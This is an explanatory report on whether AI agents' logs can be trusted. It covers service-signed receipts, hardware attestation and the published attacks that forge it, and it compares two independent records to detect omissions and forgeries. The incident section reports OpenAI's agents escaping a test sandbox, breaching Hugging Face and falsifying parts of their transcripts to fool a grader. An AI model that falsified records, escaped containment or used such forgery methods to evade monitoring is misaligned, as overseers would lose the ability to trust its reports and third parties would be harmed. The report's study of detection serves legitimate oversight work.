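Figuera timed Sello on a laptop. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, and each package was 467 bytes. Checking receipts in large batches took slightly longer, 0.32 milliseconds each, so a firm could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. The benchmark used a mock log inside the same program, so it leaves out the delay of sending a package to a real log. A service could send the package after it has answered the agent, so speed is unlikely to stop anyone from using Sello.

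The bigger obstacle is that services have to choose to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and admits that services currently have no reason to sign receipts. He suggests this might change if the law required receipts, if payment systems settled only calls that have one, or if customers paid more for services that issue them. Until then, a firm can get something similar only from services it runs or whose contracts it can influence.

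A service could also collude with the vendor and sign a false receipt. Collusion is harder when an action involves several independent services, because all of them would have to sign consistent false receipts. If the agent does something without calling a participating service, no receipt exists. Figuera sketches, but hasn't built, a partial remedy in which certain services send regular "heartbeat" receipts whether or not the agent calls them, though the vendor could block those too.

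Even when every service takes part, the firm's search may return an incomplete set of receipts. The log's proof shows that a given receipt is in the log, but it doesn't show that the log's operator returned every matching receipt. An operator could hold twenty receipts and return ten, and all ten would pass every check. The search can also fail when the operator is honest, because Sigstore's Rekor, the log that Sello uses, may not support searches by token hash without an extra index.

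The firm could guard against this by downloading the whole log and searching it locally. Services could also send each receipt to several logs, or a log could sign a statement that its answer is complete. Sello's current version doesn't guarantee a complete set of receipts. It also can't recover receipts if the firm loses its private key.

Figuera compares Sello with seven similar schemes and finds that none combines a signature by the receiving service, encryption to the owner, a public log and a search that the owner can run. In most of them, the signature comes from the agent's side, for example from a proxy that the agent's operator runs. Figuera is a little harsh on one scheme, Signet. He gives it no credit in his table for signatures by the receiving service, although his text says that tool servers have signed their responses with their own keys since Signet's version 0.4. A firm that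 can collect such signatures directly from its services may not need the rest of Sello.

### Recorders in trusted hardware

Whoever runs a gateway can replace its code with a version that skips certain files. Trusted hardware is meant to make such a swap detectable. Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypt its memory so that the machine's owner can't read it or change what runs inside. An outsider can then use remote attestation to verify which program the processor loaded there.

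Suppose the vendor runs a recorder in such an environment and the firm wants to check it:

1. When the recorder starts, the hardware computes a hash of its code, called a measurement.
2. The firm's verifier sends a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the random number with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the measurement with the hash of code that the firm has reviewed.

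The random number prevents the vendor from replaying an old answer from before the recorder was tampered with. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) also includes a hash of the agent's recorded outcome in the signed statement, which ties that outcome to the machine's state.

Sokolov tried this with a software imitation of a security chip. The verifier accepted a genuine statement and flagged one with a different model measurement. It rejected a replayed statement and a genuine statement with a forged outcome attached. The "model" was a stand-in hash, so the test shows that the steps work together but not how well real hardware would resist an attack.

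*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one of the main attestation systems, says that attestation proves what code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. A recorder with a bug that drops long file names would pass every time. Attestation also can't show that the harness sent every event to the recorder, so the recorder has to be placed where the agent can't avoid it.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) does this by running the agent inside the checked program. A wrapper with public code handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs, including any tool calls, while the developer's agent stays private. Each reply comes with an attestation containing a hash of the user's input and the agent's response. The paper uses the wrapper to prove that a safety filter ran, but a recorder could work the same way. Customers could then check the recording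 code while the vendor kept its harness secret.

### What attacks on trusted hardware imply

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on protected hardware, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, all of which require physical access to the machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail could in some cases extract secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. Anyone with such a key could produce a valid attestation for a recorder that never ran in protected hardware.

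Intel said it does not guarantee that its memory encryption will prevent the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks. It advised anyone who relies on attestation to find out how well the platform is physically protected. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that an attacker has to install a device on the machine, so a tightly guarded data centre resists these attacks better.

Such attacks now require less bulky equipment on servers with DDR5, a newer type of memory. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged an attestation on Intel's TDX, which would let a virtual machine with a backdoor pass as a trusted one. The attacker needs control of the server's software, one brief visit to the machine, and $159 in parts. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reported that a simple software patch isn't feasible, that the attack has a more limited effect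 on AMD's system, and that both companies exclude attacks that require physical access from their threat models.

Guards at the data centre aren't enough either. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde forged attestation reports on AMD's system with software alone. According to Tom's Hardware, a malicious cloud host could do this without physical access to the machine, and the attack worked every time.

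Attestation can also be genuine but come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. An attacker could wait for a client to verify a legitimate server through attestation, then redirect the client's data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A firm could therefore verify a legitimate recorder while its agent's events went to another machine.

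How much this matters depends on whom the firm suspects. A hijacked agent or a remote intruder is unlikely to have physical access to the servers or control of the host's software, so attestation remains useful against both. It is much weaker against a vendor that owns the servers, because the vendor's staff have the access these attacks require. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre insiders among the possible attackers. A firm that suspects the vendor should want the recorder on hardware that the vendor neither owns nor administers. A forged attestation could let the vendor run a compromised recorder from then on, though it wouldn't help the vendor rewrite earlier logs whose checkpoints outsiders already hold.

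### HANSARD's five recording points

HANSARD combines several of these ideas, but only on paper. Sardianos and colleagues call it an architecture rather than a system, and they report no prototype and no experiments. It places recorders at five points:

| Recording point | What it would capture for the document agent |
|---|---|
| Model call | The prompt that contained the employee's instruction |
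| Tool call | The requests to open the two files and send the email |
| Message between agents | A question to another agent about which accounts the auditor needs |
| Memory write | A note to use the same folder next month |
| Delegation | Handing the email to a separate mail agent |

The researchers chose these points because an agent can't act without passing through them. The recorders aren't agents, so a hidden instruction in a document can't steer them. They keep their signing keys in trusted hardware.

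Each recorder numbers the entries in its channel, so a deletion leaves a gap. If opening payroll.xlsx is tool call 42 and someone deletes that entry, a monitor can raise an alarm as soon as call 43 arrives. The monitor can also tell how many entries are missing, which it couldn't do with a hash chain alone, and it doesn't have to recompute any hashes. The recorders also sign and chain their entries and continuously publish hashes of the log, so the vendor can't renumber the entries afterwards without being detected.

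The numbers reveal missing records only if the recorder numbers every event. A dishonest recorder could skip the payroll file and give number 42 to the email, leaving no gap. Trusted hardware makes it harder to install such a recorder, though the recent attacks weaken that protection. Sardianos and colleagues concede that a colluding recorder can't be defeated within one organisation. At best, a contradiction with a recorder elsewhere can expose it, for example if the vendor's recorder has 42 tool calls and the firm's services have receipts for 43.

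An action through an unrecorded channel doesn't leave a gap either. HANSARD therefore requires the organisation deploying the agent to publish a signed profile before the agent starts work, listing the channels it records and those it knows it doesn't record. An investigator can then tell evidence that nobody arranged to collect from evidence that has disappeared. An organisation could write such a list today without adopting the rest of the design.

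HANSARD also limits what an investigator may conclude. A sealed and complete record from one recorder supports only a description of what it recorded. To claim that something caused the harm, the investigator needs to replay the run with parts removed and see whether the harm still occurs. To name a responsible party, they also need consistent records from independent recorders in separate organisations. The replay may be impossible when a provider changes its model without notice. Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether recording at all five points would be affordable for a busy agent.

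## Have agents and platforms altered or lost logs?

A firm can't guard its logs equally well against every threat, and the four positions differ on whether its main concern should be its own staff, a hijacked agent, the vendor or a harness that never wrote the entry. Knowing how logs have been altered or lost in practice helps a firm set priorities.

Published incidents support some of these worries much better than others. In 2026 agents tried to falsify their own records. Microsoft has lost customers' logs by accident and has failed to log some actions by its AI products. No incident described here involved a vendor's staff secretly rewriting a customer's log, but that would also be the hardest failure for outsiders to discover.

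### OpenAI's agents and their transcripts

The best evidence about agents comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents that were mostly stuck on these tasks escaped from their test environment and swapped discoveries on a message board they improvised on an internal server. On July 11 they reached Hugging Face's production systems.

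*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents tried to alter their own transcripts and falsified parts of about 7% of those examined, all on a small scale. For this investigation, METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

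In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents changed some logs they could reach, but that the researchers never saw them edit the stored record from which the transcripts came. Keeping that record out of the agents' reach therefore seems to have prevented edits. The transcripts still contained false information, and a hash chain would have preserved it along with everything else.

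OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. That is consistent with the 7% figure only if OpenAI means changes to existing log entries, or if its graders read a different log from the one the researchers read.

The 7% isn't a rate for agents in general, because the researchers analysed only agents that had used the message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched on the test. An unreleased research model, trained to be unusually persistent, did most of the work, without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. The true figure for the agents they analysed could also be higher. Greenblatt describes the falsifications they saw as easy to notice, so they could have missed more careful ones. The researchers also left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

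The agents mostly tried to fool an automated grader, which they wrongly expected to check their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (Reuters, in Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't respond when asked whether there had been any such attempts. A firm that automatically scores its agents on their logs may give them a similar reason to falsify those logs.

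### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face first had to investigate without OpenAI's logs. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), the company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them.

Much of that evidence came from a code sandbox run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing service. The agents had taken over the sandbox and directed the attack from there. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the fuller timeline that Hugging Face published later in July. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox, reconstructed about 17,600 actions from them, and compared these with its own platform logs.

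Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. This made the sandbox's log especially valuable, because a command that fails inside the sandbox leaves no trace on Hugging Face's servers.

The 17,600 actions are a minimum, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the agents' logs. It deciphered most, but not all, of the encoded data the agents had sent. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as investigators found after decoding. The agents had used many short-lived sandboxes. In *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, the lawyer Ralph Losey (2026) warns companies that the most important witness may be a temporary system "whose memory expired on schedule".

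Hugging Face revised its description of how long the attack lasted, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The recovered actions cover about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half. Investigators need the correct dates to know which logs to collect.

Hugging Face also lacked the agents' reasoning, so it inferred from their actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Only OpenAI, the model's developer, held transcripts that included the reasoning. Wijk and colleagues, who could read it, concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

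The agents had administrator rights in the sandbox, so they could have deleted or edited the logs that Hugging Face later retrieved. Hugging Face could check the actions that reached its own servers, but not those that stayed inside the sandbox or went to other companies. If the sandbox's host had sent a record of commands and connections to storage the agents couldn't reach, investigators could have used it to look for missing actions and check the recovered ones. Hugging Face had no control over the sandbox, so, like any victim of somebody else's agent, it depended on logging decisions that other companies made before the attack.

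The two companies identified the attacker only by comparing records. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On July 20, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the storage account the agents had used.

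The message board is weaker evidence of who did what. According to Losey, one agent noticed that anybody could post under any name, and agents discussed signing their messages to expose impostors.

### What Copilot did not log

In the next two cases, Microsoft's software never created a record, so there was none to alter or lose. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, can open a company's files on a user's behalf, and the audit log should show when it does. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that the log sometimes omitted this access.

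Korman explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that Copilot could summarise a file without the log showing that it had opened it. A user could cause this by asking for a summary without a link. It could also happen by chance, and Korman came across it while testing a feature that Pistachio was developing. If the document agent had been Copilot, the log might not have mentioned payroll.xlsx.

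Microsoft scheduled its full fix for August 17. It classed the flaw as important but didn't give it a public vulnerability number, and on August 14 it told Korman that it didn't plan to disclose the problem. Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the flaw at a security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*, so customers' logs may have been unreliable for at least a year. The fault was that entries were missing, so the word "falsified" in the article's headline is too strong.

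The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists the case as an AI incident but describes no specific harm. The lack of reported harm isn't very reassuring, because the missing log entries might have revealed misuse.

The other gap was in Copilot Studio, which Microsoft's customers use to build their own agents. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), Microsoft failed to log four kinds of administrative change in August and September 2025, although its documentation listed all four as logged. Someone with editing rights could remove an agent's login requirement, turn off the recording of its conversations, share it with other users or publish a new version without leaving an entry in the audit log. If the recording was turned off, an investigator might not have realised that conversations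 were missing. Anthropic's Activity Feed, by contrast, records who switched the feed off.

Datadog confirmed in October that all four kinds of change were appearing in the log. In November two were missing again. Microsoft planned another fix for January 2026. After that, one of the two appeared only some of the time, and in March Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog sells log monitoring and benefits when customers doubt Microsoft's logs, but Microsoft had also reproduced the original gap.

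Korman and Datadog's researchers both found these gaps by performing an action and then looking for its log entry. Any customer can run the same test, and it is worth repeating regularly because Copilot Studio's log passed in October but failed in November.

### Logs lost by accident

Microsoft's best-known accidental loss of logs began in September 2024, when a bug fix in its log-collection service triggered another bug in the programs that upload log data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* quotes Microsoft's review, which dates the start to 23:00 UTC on September 2. Microsoft detected the problem on September 5 but took two weeks to introduce a workaround, which only partly worked. According to the security company Mitiga, the gaps in the logs continued until October 3. Some of the data is permanently lost.

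The affected records included sign-ins and security alerts. A firm that investigated a suspected intrusion that month could have found no sign of it in the logs and wrongly concluded that it had not happened.

Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had informed all affected customers and that the loss was unrelated to a security breach. But only a customer's global administrators and designated privacy readers could read the notice listed in cloudscout.one's *Multiple Services* (2024). An outside auditor who relied on the logs would have had to learn about the gap from one of them.

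Responders can also destroy evidence while repairing a system. In early July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents overloaded the internal server that held their message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company then rebuilt the server, which cleared the board. Responders had preserved the server's storage when they took it offline, according to OpenAI's technical report. The people leading the response didn't yet understand what the message board was, so if they had saved only what looked important that day, they might have lost almost two months of messages between agents.

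Monitoring companies have had shorter interruptions. According to WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026), a background task that delivered Microsoft 365 data to its monitoring service stopped working properly on January 24, 2026. WatchGuard took two and a half days to fix it, and some of its threat detection was degraded until then. In June 2025, Datadog's feed of Microsoft 365 audit logs had a delay that took about a day to resolve, according to the status tracker IsDown (2025). There have probably been many similar interruptions.

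### Customers and their own records

None of these cases involves a customer that altered an agent's records or hid them from an investigator. This is weak evidence that customers don't do so, because a firm that edits its own log may be the only party that ever sees the original, whereas thousands of customers may notice when a large vendor loses logs. Losey points out that concealing and destroying evidence are old forms of misconduct, and there is no obvious reason agents' logs would be exempt.

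The Hugging Face incident shows how much control an organisation has when it deploys the agents, runs the platform and holds the logs, as OpenAI did. OpenAI decided which dates the METR and Redwood investigation would cover and could redact non-public information. When the researchers pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a broader set, which still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

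Wijk and colleagues got their two main sources, the transcripts and the contents of the message board, from OpenAI. They praise the company's openness, and nothing in their report suggests that OpenAI hid evidence. But if a less cooperative company had left out the worst transcripts, researchers in the same position might not have been able to tell.

### Which protections would have helped

The four positions would have made very different contributions in these cases.

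| What went wrong | Log left with the vendor | Log in the customer's storage | Outside witness | Second writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts | Protected the stored record | Would also protect it, if the agents had no access | Little help, because the passages were false when written | Could have contradicted the false passages |
| Hugging Face recovered only part of the agents' logs | OpenAI held the reasoning and other missing evidence | Protected only Hugging Face's own logs | Could have shown whether anyone had changed the sandbox's log | A recorder run by the sandbox's host could have filled gaps |
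| Copilot opened files without logging it | No help | Would have preserved an incomplete log | No help | The file store could have logged every file opened |
| Copilot Studio didn't log changes to agents | No help | Would have preserved an incomplete log | No help | Regular copies of each agent's settings would have revealed many changes |
| Microsoft lost logs in September 2024 | The loss happened here | No help with records that never arrived | Might have revealed a gap, but couldn't restore the records | The firm's own applications could have recorded some of the sign-ins |

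A second writer could have helped in every row, which is a good argument for having one, but it wouldn't always have been independent. In the Copilot case, Microsoft also runs the file store, so a separate log there could have exposed a bug but wouldn't protect a customer if Microsoft were dishonest.

Missing coverage and accidental loss seem to be the most common failures, so a firm should probably prepare for them first. But a handful of cases can't show how often each failure happens, because nobody knows how many logs were complete and unaltered over the same period. Microsoft appears often in these cases partly because many companies use its logs and many researchers test them. Agents may also falsify their records more often as firms give them longer and harder tasks, which is hard to predict from one incident with an unreleased model.

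Outside witnesses do badly in the table because they mainly serve to expose a party that rewrites a log, and none of these cases involved a vendor doing that. The cases don't show that vendors never rewrite logs, because a rewrite can be harder to detect than missing data. A researcher can find missing coverage with a simple test, and a vendor usually notices when its log data stops arriving. A skilfully rewritten log may be detectable only by comparing it with an earlier copy or checkpoint that the firm saved before the incident.

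## Does an unaltered log show what happened?

Suppose the firm did save an earlier checkpoint and the vendor's log still matches it, so nobody has rewritten the log since then. The firm now wants to tell its employees that the document agent never emailed their salaries to anyone, and the log contains no such email. The firm can say so only if the log lists every email the agent sent.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, by Yue Zhao and colleagues, contains a short proof that no auditor can safely conclude from a valid signed log that the agent followed the rules.

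### Two histories with the same log

The proof concerns claims about everything an agent did, such as "a person approved every external email". It makes these assumptions:

- The agent and the team that runs it write their own log and may sign it. They may leave out an action, but they never record one that didn't happen.
- An independent recorder, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The team under audit can't alter those records.
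- An auditor's decision rule is sound if it never confirms a false claim and never rejects a true one.

The same unaltered log can fit two different histories. In one, the agent sent emails A and B, and a person approved both. In the other, the agent also sent email C, which nobody approved and the log omits. The log contains only A and B in both histories, with identical hashes and signatures, so an auditor who has only the log can't confirm or reject the claim that a person approved every email the agent sent.

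Signatures don't reveal that C is missing, because the team signs only the entries it wrote. An outside checkpoint doesn't reveal it either, because it commits the team to a log that never included C.

Assuming that nobody invents entries favors the team under audit. Even if every entry is true, the log does not fully show what happened, and real logs can also contain false entries. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts.

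The proof counts a rule as sound only if it is never wrong, but courts and financial auditors often act on evidence that leaves some doubt. Zhao and colleagues leave out sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter), which auditors use to handle that doubt. A log from a team with no reason to hide anything is still evidence of what the team's agent did, but hashing and signing the log don't make it better evidence that nothing is missing.

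### The fourth email

Zhao and colleagues describe an invented firm whose document agent emails files to outsiders. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. This is too vague to check, so the researchers rewrite the claim to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to check it, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The new claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. This policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends the email.

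The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server records each approval as a "grant", and the mail gateway records each delivery.

The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every such email and that each one complied. It is contradicted if the records show even one violation. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

The auditor checks the agent's log and finds that every hash and signature is valid. The log lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorization server has no grant for this email, so if the agent sent it, the firm broke its policy. If a person sent it, the claim doesn't apply. The auditor can't reach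 a verdict on the fourth email until another record, such as the gateway's record of which program connected, identifies the sender.

Nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint, so somebody could also have deleted the entry and rebuilt the chain without detection. An outside checkpoint could have exposed the deletion, but it couldn't have shown who sent the email. The sender would have been easier to identify if the firm had given the agent its own mail account.

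The case includes four other situations:

| What the auditor has | Finding | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable | Settings don't show which emails the agent sent |
| Three logs that agree on one email, including a prior approval | That email complied | Three separate writers recorded matching details |
| A confirmation in the agent's own chat window, but no grant in the server's complete log | The March claim is contradicted | P-7 requires a grant from the server |
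| An email with no grant on record, from an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecidable for that email | The missing grant may have been in the lost log |

One confirmed violation contradicts a firm's claim that it complied all month, so an auditor can establish a violation from incomplete records but needs complete ones to confirm that there were none. Financial auditors test separately whether recorded transactions happened and whether the books include every transaction. For the second test, they start from outside documents and trace them into the books. An agent's log has no such outside documents unless somebody arranges for them.

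The researchers invented these records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case can't show how often real logs omit an email.

### Logging the action before it happens

The proof holds only if an action can go unlogged. Some designs try to prevent this by saving each log entry before allowing the action. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes such a system and concludes that its audit trail is complete and tamper-evident. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) states more carefully that there must be no way for an action to happen before its entry exists. Telling an agent to log its own actions doesn't meet that condition.

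This is a fair answer to the proof, but the condition depends on the firm's passwords and network, and the log can't show whether it holds. Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, tested what happens when the condition fails. A central service approved and dispatched every action, and its ledger matched the outside world, with 18 commands and 18 effects. Salas then added eight actions that used their own credentials and bypassed the service. The ledger contained none of the eight but still passed its internal checks. The system that received the actions kept a separate journal, which exposed all eight within about 0.13 seconds and produced no false alarms when nothing bypassed the service.

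The test ran on one machine and assumed that the outside journal was complete. Detection also came after each action had taken effect, too late to stop an email. Still, a firm that relies on such a log should compare it with the receiving services' records, in case the agent has a credential that bypasses the central service.

### What sixteen frameworks record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote the log itself, and in the one case where the log had a checksum, the framework computed that too. The other thirteen kept no such log.

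A language model read the source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no such record. People checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit covers only the software as published, so it would miss any recorder a firm adds itself. It leaves out Claude Code, whose source isn't public.

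The researchers then added a hash chain to the log of one harness, the coding agent aider, and altered what it logged as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, saying that all the tests had passed. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, as expected, because a chain covers whatever the harness logs.

SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, left content out of its logs even though no one had interfered with them. It accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several at once, or adds an unsupported setting, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests another, without saving the original reply or the rejection. Of the logs from 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 19 lacked at least one tool call that the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing, two of them for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

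In the refused cases, the log omits an attempted action rather than a completed one, but the omission can still matter a great deal. If the document agent's model had included a request for payroll.xlsx in a batch of three and the harness had refused the batch, an investigator would never learn of the request.

The gaps also depended on the model. Dai and colleagues found misleading gaps or labels in 4 of SWE-agent's 28 logs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. Their automatic check missed four of the 19 incomplete logs. Across the five harnesses they tested, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and SWE-agent wrote 31 of them. A firm that switches models should check its logs again.

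### Would a careful reader notice?

The details in a long log ought to fit together, so a careful reader might spot a false one. Dai and colleagues tested this with 115 logs from coding tasks. They copied each log and removed, changed or invented one item in the copy. They refined these changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, couldn't pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance, so the results apply to careful tampering. Each reader then saw one version at a time.

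| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, largely because it readily flagged any log as altered. Claude was best at telling altered logs from unaltered ones, but it still missed half of the alterations. Removed items were harder to find than invented ones. Claude found 39% of the removed items and 66% of the invented ones, while the people found 35% and 46%.

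Results were similar for the logs that aider had falsified. When asked directly whether each log was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. It rejected all 14 with the invented paragraph. But when the researchers asked only what had happened, Claude quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report every time. An investigator who doesn't ask whether a log is faithful may repeat its false statements.

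The models identified the underlying software fault in 74% to 91% of runs. They were much worse at judging how many of the passages they cited rested on something other than the agent's own words. Claude put the share at 87% when it was 69%, Gemini put it at 96% when it was 41%, and DeepSeek put it at 94% when it was 48%. A confident and correct explanation of an incident can therefore rest mostly on the agent's account of itself.

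Stronger models will probably notice more inconsistencies, but no reader can detect an omission if the log is identical to one with nothing left out.

### Comparing two accounts

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second writer that records what the harness can't avoid doing. The harness has to call the model, so a logging proxy saves every request and reply. The harness also has to act on the machine, so another recorder logs every program that starts, how it exits and every file that changes. Both recorders write to an append-only ledger that the harness can't edit.

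A program then compares the ledger and the harness's log in both directions. The omission check looks for items in the ledger that the log lacks. The reverse check looks for items in the log that the ledger lacks. For the document agent, the comparison might look like this:

| Item | In the ledger? | In the harness's log? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to open accounts-march.pdf | Yes | Yes | They match |
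| Request to open payroll.xlsx | Yes | No | The log omits it |
| Reply saying "I opened only the accounts" | No | Yes | The harness invented it |

If the harness changes an item instead, the original is missing from the log and the new wording is missing from the ledger.

Harnesses save their logs in different formats, so each format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines that splits the log into comparable items. The program also needs exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds, such as an error message. Too few exemptions cause false alarms, and too many could let a forgery through.

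The two checks caught all 28 of aider's falsified logs. The table below shows the results of tests that came closer to an auditor's work, in which the program read one log at a time without the original. The last column covers only the reverse check.

| Logs | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions chosen beforehand, 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
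| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm rate in the first test is unclear because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading that test's logs, which cut the false alarms from 37 to 1. Most of the 37 had the same harmless cause: the last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so it never passes through the proxy.

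The GPT-5.5 tests are much better evidence because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the runs began. The reverse check raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. The omission check correctly flagged 15 of them because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. To test whether the rules were too lenient, the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of the wrong run, and the reverse check flagged all 199. The 52 in the last row include five omissions that the original scoring script couldn't read, but that the researchers confirmed after decoding the file properly.

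Dai and colleagues next gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add an undetectable forgery to each of 100 logs. All 65 forgeries that used new text were detected, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same log passed, because the check tested only whether the logged model had ever written that sentence. With the document agent, a forger could copy a real "the user approved this" from one email to another.

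The researchers changed the rule so that each ledger entry could count as evidence for only one log entry, with an exception for tool results. The attacker knew about the change, and all 50 of its attempts in the next round failed. The stricter rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness, while the original rule had flagged none of them.

A harness can also give the model false results. In 14 runs, the researchers tried to replace a failed test result with a pass before either the model or the log received it. Eleven of those runs had a failed result to replace. The proxy logged the false pass each time, so a firm that records only model traffic would have missed all eleven. The recorder on the machine caught them because it had logged the test program's exit code, and it raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

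Giving the three models the ledger to read did not help them identify software faults more often, and in the lying-harness test the ledger misled one of them. The benefit came from having a program compare the records item by item.

The comparison takes little enough time and storage for routine use. The proxy typically added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks, although the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much because it saved a new copy whenever a harness rewrote its file.

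A second writer could also narrow down who sent the fourth email. If the ledger covers every copy of the agent and contains only three requests to send an email, a person probably sent the fourth. If it contains four, the harness left one out of its log.

### What the second writer still misses

All of these results come from fourteen coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes each. An agent that works for days may summarise its own history, hand work to other agents and use services on many machines, all of which make two records harder to match. Even in these short tasks, two of aider's logs lacked a summary that the model had written. The researchers also made most of the alterations themselves, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how often the method would catch real forgers. SWE-agent's missing calls are the best evidence that the method finds problems nobody planted.

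The recorder covers only the boundaries where it is installed. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers blocked every network route except the one through the proxy, and no other connection succeeded. Few business agents are restricted this tightly. If the document agent could reach an unmonitored messaging service, the log and the ledger might match perfectly while both omitted a message it sent there. Sardianos and colleagues would have the firm list such channels before the agent starts work.

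The recorder can miss details even at a monitored boundary. For example, it logs a program's exit code but not its output. One of the two alterations that went undetected in the main GPT-5.5 test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a run's last tool result, which never went back to the model.

The method also assumes that whoever runs the recorder is honest. In these tests, the researchers ran both the harnesses and the recorder. A vendor that did the same could leave payroll.xlsx out of both accounts, and the comparison would not reveal the omission. Zhao and colleagues' proof applies to the ledger as well as the log if the same company controls both.

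A copy held by the model provider offers some protection. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. The two checks reached the same findings with either version. When the researchers later tested two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Those all matched, but outsiders couldn't confirm the rest. The provider's copy also covers only what passed between the harness and the model, so it can't show what the agent did on the machine. And if the vendor of a hosted agent also developed its model, the copy comes from the company under suspicion.

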